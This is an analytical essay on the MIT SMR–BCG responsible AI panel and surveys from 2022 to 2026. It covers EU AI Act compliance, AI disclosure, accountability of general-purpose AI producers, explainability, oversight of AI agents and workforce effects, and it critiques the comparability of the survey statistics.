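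The report recommended expanding RAI programs quickly, evaluating third-party tools by several methods, preparing for regulation, involving the chief executive and investing more. It argued for involving the chief executive because companies with a hands-on CEO, 28% of the total, reported 58% more business benefits from RAI. Of companies with an engaged CEO, 79% said they were ready for AI regulation, compared with 22% of those whose CEO was not involved. However, CEOs may take most interest where AI is already bringing benefits. The share of RAI Leaders had risen from 16% to 29%, though the two surveys had different respondents.

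### 2024: from company values to legal duties

In 2022 the editors asked about management agendas and corporate social responsibility, which a company can largely decide for itself. By 2024 the European Union had passed its AI Act, which the editors called the first comprehensive AI law, and three of the four provocations examined here were about a statute, compulsory disclosure and international standards. The editors' advice changed less than their questions, as they still told companies to build a broad RAI program, now partly because it would help them comply.

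The first provocation of the year was still about management: "Organizations are sufficiently expanding risk management capabilities to address AI-related risks." According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management*, 62% of the panel disagreed. Katia Walsh of Harvard Business School disagreed because she thought the technology was moving too fast for anyone to do anything "sufficiently". Other panelists gave reasons that companies or governments could act on, such as a shortage of experts, the lack of accepted standards and the cost for small firms.

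A more useful dispute was over how new the risks are. Shilpa Prasad of LG Nova considered them unique in many ways, while Hardoon said that most were not specific to AI and gave data governance as an example. If Hardoon is right, a company can do much of the work of managing them by extending its existing privacy and security controls. The editors leaned toward his view, advising companies to find out where existing tools were adequate and to invest where they were not. They also recommended starting from guiding principles, continuing to learn, and acting before more laws arrived. They had also put the provocation to ChatGPT, but its bland reply about progress and "ongoing adaptation" contained no evidence about any company.

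The panel was split on whether law would help. Teemu Roos of the University of Helsinki expected companies to invest in compliance as they had for the GDPR. Yasodara Cordova of Unico IDtech recalled that privacy regulation had taken nearly a decade to improve how organizations manage risk. Marwala thought companies still had more to gain from maximizing profit than from addressing risks.

In June 2024, the panel considered whether "organizations will be ready to meet the requirements of the EU AI Act" as these took effect over the following year. The Act bans some uses of AI, imposes duties on the makers of general-purpose models and sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. In *Organizations Face Challenges in Timely Compliance with the EU AI Act*, Mills, Kiron and Renieris (2024) reported that 47% of the panel disagreed that organizations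 would be ready, 33% took no side and 20% agreed.

Part of the division came from the period the question covered. Idoia Salazar of OdiseIA, a Spanish organization for ethical AI, pointed out that the bans would apply after six months, the rules on generative AI after 12, and most high-risk requirements only after two years. Most of the hardest work therefore fell outside that period. But Rainer Hoffmann of the energy company EnBW called full compliance within a year seemingly impossible for large organizations, and Yan Chow of Automation Anywhere worried about a six-month deadline for high-risk products, apparently applying the date for the bans to the wrong systems. Some of the pessimism was therefore about a stricter timetable than the one in the law.

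Other objections would have applied under any timetable. Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute said that companies would struggle to turn the Act's legal requirements into instructions people could carry out. Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation guessed that working out the details in real products would take "the better part of a decade". But Var Shankar of the Responsible AI Institute thought that leading organizations already had the necessary governance and tools, especially in regulated industries. The writers advised companies to agree on a pace for compliance, set up an RAI program, teach their AI teams about the law and build their capacity to test systems.

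The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 or later, so a company should check the current dates before relying on the 2024 timetable.

The Act also complicates the distinction between bought and built AI. According to the business-ethics firm Ethisphere, a company that customizes a vendor's model, for example by retraining it on its own data, may become a "provider" under the law rather than just a user. It would then take on duties such as technical documentation and a formal assessment of whether the system meets the rules.

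The next provocation was that companies "should be required to make disclosures" to customers about AI in their products. In *Artificial Intelligence Disclosures Are Key to Customer Trust* (2024), Kiron, Renieris and Mills reported that 84% of the panel agreed. Supporters said disclosure lets people make informed decisions and earns their trust. Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity compared it to listing a drug's side effects.

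That large majority did not agree on a rule. Most panelists wanted companies to tell customers when they are dealing with an AI system or when one makes an important decision about them. Many also wanted disclosures about data. Laura Haaber Ihle, a Harvard researcher, saw no need for a notice when a company uses AI to sort its internal email, but thought people should know if it uses AI to profile them. Douglas Hamilton of Nasdaq said that nobody has a good definition separating AI from other software. A law would need that definition before it could require companies to disclose their use of AI.

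Hoffmann feared that AI notices would go the way of privacy statements, which people seldom read. Renieris argued similarly in *Beyond Data* that notices no longer give people real control over their data. MIT Sloan Management Review partly addressed his concern by recommending plain, well-placed disclosures designed with the help of several teams, but a customer who understands a notice may still have no alternative to the product. It also recommended that companies follow core RAI principles, go beyond what the law requires and publish details of their RAI programs. It did not recommend that they support the mandatory rules that 84% of the panel had favored.

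In October 2024, the panel considered whether there was "sufficient international alignment on emerging codes of conduct and standards" for global companies to implement RAI requirements across their organizations. The percentages in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Fragmented Landscape Is No Excuse for Global Companies* match 36 answers, with 26 panelists disagreeing, six taking no side and four agreeing. Data Privacy Brasil, where one of the panelists works, credits the article to Renieris, Kiron and Mills.

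Panelists on both sides accepted that governments and standards bodies broadly share principles such as fairness and transparency. The majority objected that these bodies define and enforce those principles differently. Ben Dias of the airline group IAG noted that the UK defines even AI itself differently from the US and the EU. Chesterman worried that organizations would "simply pick the standards they like". Nanjira Sambuli of the Carnegie Endowment took no side, but saw geopolitical competition behind the apparent agreement.

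The article's title is closer to the minority view. Amit Shah of Instalily.ai, who strongly agreed with the provocation, told companies to "stop making excuses", although he had opposed mandatory disclosure in the previous round. Hardoon also thought there was enough agreement on fundamentals to proceed. The writers could accept the majority's description of the rules and still agree with Shah that companies should act, because a company can act before governments agree. They recommended investing in compliance, settling on an internal standard, relying on core principles where the rules are unclear, and not waiting for perfect alignment.

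They left companies to choose between one global internal standard and local versions. Teddy Bekele of Land O'Lakes, who had voted with the majority, suggested following the strictest standards. That would save a company much of the work of running different programs in different countries, but the company could have to give up uses of AI that some of those countries allow.

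## 2025 and 2026: who answers for AI models, agents and effects on jobs

In 2025 the editors moved from asking whether companies could comply with AI laws to asking who should be accountable for AI when several parties are involved. For example, one company may train a model, another may build it into a product, and an employee of a third may act on its output. The panel has also grown, from more than 20 members in 2023, by MIT Sloan Management Review's count, to more than 50 now. The group that answers changes each round, so a difference between a 2022 percentage and a 2025 one doesn't show that the same experts changed their minds.

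### The makers of general-purpose AI

The first round of 2025 was about general-purpose AI (GPAI), meaning models that can do many kinds of tasks and that other companies build into their own products. The panel considered the statement that GPAI producers such as DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic "can be held accountable for how their products are developed." According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Hold General-Purpose AI Producers Accountable*, 73% of the panel agreed.

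Panelists could interpret the word "can" differently. Teemu Roos of the University of Helsinki strongly agreed and could hardly imagine anyone disagreeing, since any company can answer for how it makes things. Philip Dawson of Armilla AI also agreed, but wrote that developers of these models "remain largely insulated from liability in practice." The 73% figure is therefore not evidence that the law already applies to GPAI producers.

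The best argument for holding producers of AI models accountable is that they control and know things their customers don't. Dawson pointed out that binding rules mostly apply to the companies that build or deploy applications, so a deployer takes the blame even when the fault lies in the underlying model. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University said that producers often supply systems "as is", without guarantees. Damini Satija of Amnesty International objected to voluntary principles that companies can roll back "with zero accountability". Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore noted that a university developing an AI therapist would have to satisfy an ethics panel, while a private company would not.

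Amit Shah of Instalily compared AI companies to a carmaker, which can't be responsible for every reckless driver. The comparison is a good argument about misuse, but the provocation was about development, and a carmaker is responsible for faulty brakes. Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank used the same comparison to argue for shared duties, in which manufacturers meet safety standards, distributors check that cars are fit for sale and drivers learn to drive.

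Causation is a harder problem for supporters. Ben Dias of the airline group IAG said it is still hard to tell whether a fault comes from the producer's model or from the way someone deployed or used it. An injured person who can't show which it was may well lose in court.

That difficulty matters less for duties about process, because a regulator can check whether a producer filtered its training data, tested its own model for weaknesses by attacking it and documented the known limits without tracing a particular injury. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI and Yan Chow of Automation Anywhere listed duties of this kind. Rainer Hoffmann of the energy company EnBW noted that the EU's AI Act already requires GPAI producers to supply technical information to the European AI Office and to companies that build on their models. Shelley McKinley of GitHub wanted such duties to fall on the sellers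 of commercial products and not on developers of open-source components. The Act relaxes some requirements for open models, but not for those with "systemic risks".

The magazine's advice went further than in 2024, when it had stopped short of backing compulsory disclosure. It called binding rules necessary but not sufficient, and suggested independent watchdogs to enforce audits and investigate complaints. It also asked producers to accept liability for harm their models cause. Producer liability was probably easier to recommend to business readers than compulsory disclosure, since most companies buy these models and would gain if the makers took on more of the liability.

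### Who holds companies to account now

The program's third executive survey, from spring 2025, covered the companies' own accountability. According to BCG's 2026 article on the results, 87% of respondents said internal entities primarily hold their organization accountable for its use of AI, while only 7.5% named external regulators. BCG found this surprising because many people had expected regulation to be the main driver.

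The low figure for regulators is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because most duties under the EU's AI Act had not yet begun when the managers answered. Respondents could also have named their board even if it questioned managers about AI because a law required it to. The 87% may include some outside influence too, since BCG gives customer feedback as an example of internal pressure.

The survey is compatible with the panel's calls for binding rules, because the managers described who oversees their companies, while panelists such as Satija were saying who ought to oversee the makers of GPAI. If anything, the 87% fits Satija's complaint that companies mostly govern themselves. A board can be strict, but it works for the company, and people harmed by the company's AI usually have little say over the board. The figure would count against binding rules only if internal oversight worked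 well, which the survey question didn't cover.

BCG suggested that companies are reacting to visible failures of generative AI, and cited a 51% rise in 2025 in the incidents recorded by the AI Incident Database. An earlier BCG paper on AI agents (BCG, 2025) cited the same database but put the rise from 2024 to 2025 at 21%, possibly because its figure covered only part of the year. A rise of either size could explain why boards worry about AI, but not why so few respondents named regulators.

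### Can human oversight replace explanations?

The next provocation was "Effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability in AI systems." Explainability here means that people can get a clear and meaningful account of why a system made a certain decision. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability*, 23 of the 30 panelists (77%) disagreed with the statement.

Most of them argued that oversight and explanations work together, because a person can't properly check a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Gupta warned that without knowing those reasons, human involvement becomes "a rubber stamp". Richard Benjamins of RAIght.ai thought a doctor should not accept a diagnosis from an error-prone system without understanding it. But if reviewers need explanations to be effective, then "effective" oversight already includes explanations, which makes the provocation false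 almost by definition.

Renato Leite Monteiro of the telecommunications group e& gave a reason that doesn't depend on the definition. He said explanations let people understand and challenge automated decisions that affect them. Someone who is refused a loan needs to know why in order to appeal, and knowing that a bank employee approved the refusal helps little. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from organizations that use high-risk systems, and South Korea's AI law has similar requirements.

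The opposing argument is that modern systems often can't provide the explanations the majority wants. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management called explainability "a fallacy" because AI reasoning now rivals the human brain in complexity. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute wanted both explanations and oversight, but accepted that explanation is sometimes impossible and that strong oversight and expertise must then replace it.

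Douglas Hamilton of Nasdaq also noted that people want explanations that match their gut feeling or expertise, but AI systems often give computational explanations instead. A company that picks explanations because reviewers find them satisfying could therefore make wrong decisions easier to approve.

The magazine's advice accepted more of the minority's view than one would expect from the vote. It recommended logs, confidence scores and flags for difficult decisions, and told companies to compare how often reviewers reject a system's outputs in practice and in testing. If reviewers rejected 8% of outputs in testing but reject 1% of similar ones after launch, they may have stopped looking closely. A company can make this comparison without having an explanation for any single decision. The magazine also warned that overemphasizing explainability where practical constraints limit it can create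 a false sense of control.

### Agents that act before anyone reviews them

Agentic AI systems pursue goals by deciding and acting with little human supervision, so reviewers have less chance to intervene. An employee can refuse a system's recommendation, but an agent may send a payment before anyone reviews it. In another round in 2025, 69% of the panel agreed that agentic AI needs new management approaches and 25% disagreed.

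The case for new approaches rests on agents' speed and autonomy. Managers usually control work by approving important steps and checking results at intervals, which only works if someone has time to step in. An agent can take thousands of actions between two checks, including some that nobody listed in advance. BCG's paper on agents added that some upgrades could have dramatic effects without triggering a comprehensive review. Few companies had much experience to draw on. In a separate MIT SMR–BCG study from November 2025, 10% of organizations said they had given AI decision-making powers, and respondents expected this to reach 35% in three years.

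Opponents replied that people, not software, must answer for what happens. An agent can't lose its job or pay damages, so a company that blames the agent in effect holds nobody accountable. Companies also have long experience with employees and contractors who act without asking. They set spending limits, require a second signature for large sums, audit accounts and make a manager responsible for the team. Talk of a new kind of management could even do harm by leading managers to think that some of their responsibility had passed to the machine.

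The two sides are closer than their votes imply, since someone can believe both that only people can answer for an agent and that they need new methods to do it. They still disagree about whether the old controls work when one manager is responsible for far more decisions than anyone can read.

The resulting article recommended keeping people answerable for outcomes and also letting AI make the decision in defined cases. These recommendations are compatible if people define the cases beforehand. The agent then makes each decision, and a manager who didn't make it still answers for having delegated that kind of decision, for the limits and for the results.

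Suppose a retailer lets an agent approve refunds of up to $100, and it handles 10,000 a day. Reviewing them all at a minute each would take about 167 hours, so the manager checks a random 200. If 1% of the refunds are wrong, the sample will include at least one error on about 87% of days (1 − 0.99^200). If only 0.1% are wrong, it will include an error on about 18% of days, although the agent still makes around ten mistakes a day. The manager can reasonably answer for both kinds of fault, because sampling soon exposes frequent errors and the $100 limit keeps the losses from rare ones small.

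The same arrangement would work poorly for an agent that orders drugs in a hospital, where a single rare mistake could kill someone. So the two recommendations are compatible when mistakes are minor or easy to reverse, but much less so when they are rare and grave. They also depend on the manager being able to see what the agent is doing and stop it. Otherwise, the manager would only take the blame for someone else's choice of software. An upgrade can also cause problems, because the company may have set the agent's limits for a version that behaved differently.

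### Effects on jobs

Employees who monitored AI systems reported 12% more mental fatigue than those who didn't, according to a study by BCG and the University of California, Riverside, described in People Managing People's *There's a Name for What's Happening to Your Employees' Judgment*. The panel considered effects of this kind in April 2026, when it discussed whether responsible AI should cover AI's impact on the workforce as well as risks from the systems themselves. Nearly 80% of the panel agreed that it should, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *Responsible AI and Workforce Impact*.

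Renieris, Kiron, Mills and Kleppe wrote the article on that round. According to People Managing People, they named overreliance, skills atrophy, disempowerment, work intensification and "AI brain fry", the mental fatigue of using or overseeing more AI than a person can handle. They wanted companies to weigh these effects before committing to a tool, and to tell workers how AI would change or eliminate their tasks.

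In the BCG and Riverside study, 14% of workers using AI reported "brain fry", and they made 39% more major mistakes than the others. But a heavy workload could cause both the fatigue and the mistakes. One study offers somewhat better evidence of skills atrophy. Gastroenterologists who had used AI during colonoscopies performed worse without it than they had before they ever used it.

Bruno Bioni, the founder of Data Privacy Brasil, strongly agreed with the provocation, pointing to digital labor platforms, where algorithms set prices, allocate shifts and rank workers. These systems exist to govern people's work, so a review limited to accuracy and bias would miss their main effect. For example, a system could cut everyone's pay accurately and without bias. Bioni wanted collective agreements to give workers consultation before deployment, information about automated decisions and limits on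 surveillance. This would give workers more power than an internal review, in which managers could listen to them and then ignore them.

About a fifth of the panel did not agree, though some of them may have taken no side. The case for disagreeing is reasonable. A responsible AI team can test a system and delay its launch, but it seldom decides how many people a company employs, and it seldom pays to retrain them. Job losses may also come from a system that works exactly as intended, and no technical test can show whether those losses are acceptable. This is a better argument against leaving effects on jobs to the AI team than against considering them at all. People Managing People notes that heads of human resources, who are usually responsible for such questions, are rarely involved when companies choose AI tools.

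There is still no agreement on who should bear the burden of AI's effects on jobs. Career Ahead's *Responsible AI’s Workforce Impact Demands Attention* describes disagreement over whether the companies deploying AI should bear it alone or share it with governments and educational institutions. Nwulu and Adepoju (2026), in *Tripartite Accountability in AI-Driven Workforce Displacement*, argue for dividing it among employers, workers and governments. They cite Renieris and colleagues for the warning that workforce impact has been everybody's responsibility and so nobody's in particular. A three-way division could leave the same problem unless each party knows what it is responsible for.

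Nwulu and Adepoju give an economic reason for public funding of training. Employers spend too little on general training because they fear losing the retrained workers to competitors. Singapore's government therefore pays a significant part of companies' training costs, while the United States spends only about 0.1% of its GDP on retraining, job placement and similar programs. They also found that most employers' duties toward displaced workers rest on voluntary codes, negotiated agreements and official guidance, which companies can follow selectively.

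Who should pay for AI's harm to workers probably depends on whether those workers keep their jobs. A company whose tools exhaust or deskill its staff gets the productivity gains and can measure the damage, so it makes sense for the company to pay. When it lays people off, much of the cost falls on them and on the public, and the company has little reason to cover it unless a law or a union contract requires it to. A review before purchase can address exhaustion and deskilling far more easily than the costs of layoffs.

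### Have responsible AI programs matured?

BCG mainly concluded from the 2025 survey that programs had spread faster than they had matured. It reported that 85% of respondents were implementing responsible AI, compared with 52% that had a program in 2022, while the share with "fully mature" programs had risen by only nine percentage points. BCG left the 2023 survey out of this comparison. Nearly a quarter of companies were quickly rolling out basics such as policies and training, and 30% were building a deeper technical foundation even if it took longer.

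| | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,093 | 1,240 | 1,221 |
| Countries | 96 | 87 | 70 |
| Industries | 22 | 59 | 29 |
| Share in the most mature group | 16% | 29% | 25% |

With 2023 included, BCG's slight rise becomes a jump of 13 points in one year followed by a fall of four over the next two. Chance alone would not produce such a jump, since each figure would have a margin of error of only about 2.5 points either way if these were random samples. The share of companies with mature programs is also unlikely to have nearly doubled in a year, given how long it takes to hire specialists and change how a company works. More likely, different kinds of companies answered, or the measure changed.

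Each sample covered fewer countries than the last, and maturity had varied by region in BCG's 2021 survey. The number of industries rose from 22 to 59, then fell to 29, which suggests that the team changed its categories as well as its respondents.

The measure is also a problem because the figures for 2022 and 2023 are the shares of RAI Leaders, a group whose boundary changed with each year's sample. BCG's 2026 article calls both the 16% and the 25% "fully mature" without giving the criteria for either.

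BCG reported that nearly a third of responsible AI initiatives were less than a year old in 2025 and another 40% were between one and three years old, so a little under 30% could have existed when the first survey ran in spring 2022. If those are shares of the 85% of companies implementing responsible AI, only about a quarter of all respondents had a program that old. Yet 52% of managers in 2022 had said their organization had one. Some companies may have relaunched older programs and counted from the new date, but a gap this wide suggests that the surveys reached different kinds of companies or that managers understood "program" differently. The rise from 52% to 85% is therefore no more reliable as a trend than the maturity figures. To measure progress, the team would have to ask the same companies the same questions again and use a fixed standard of maturity.
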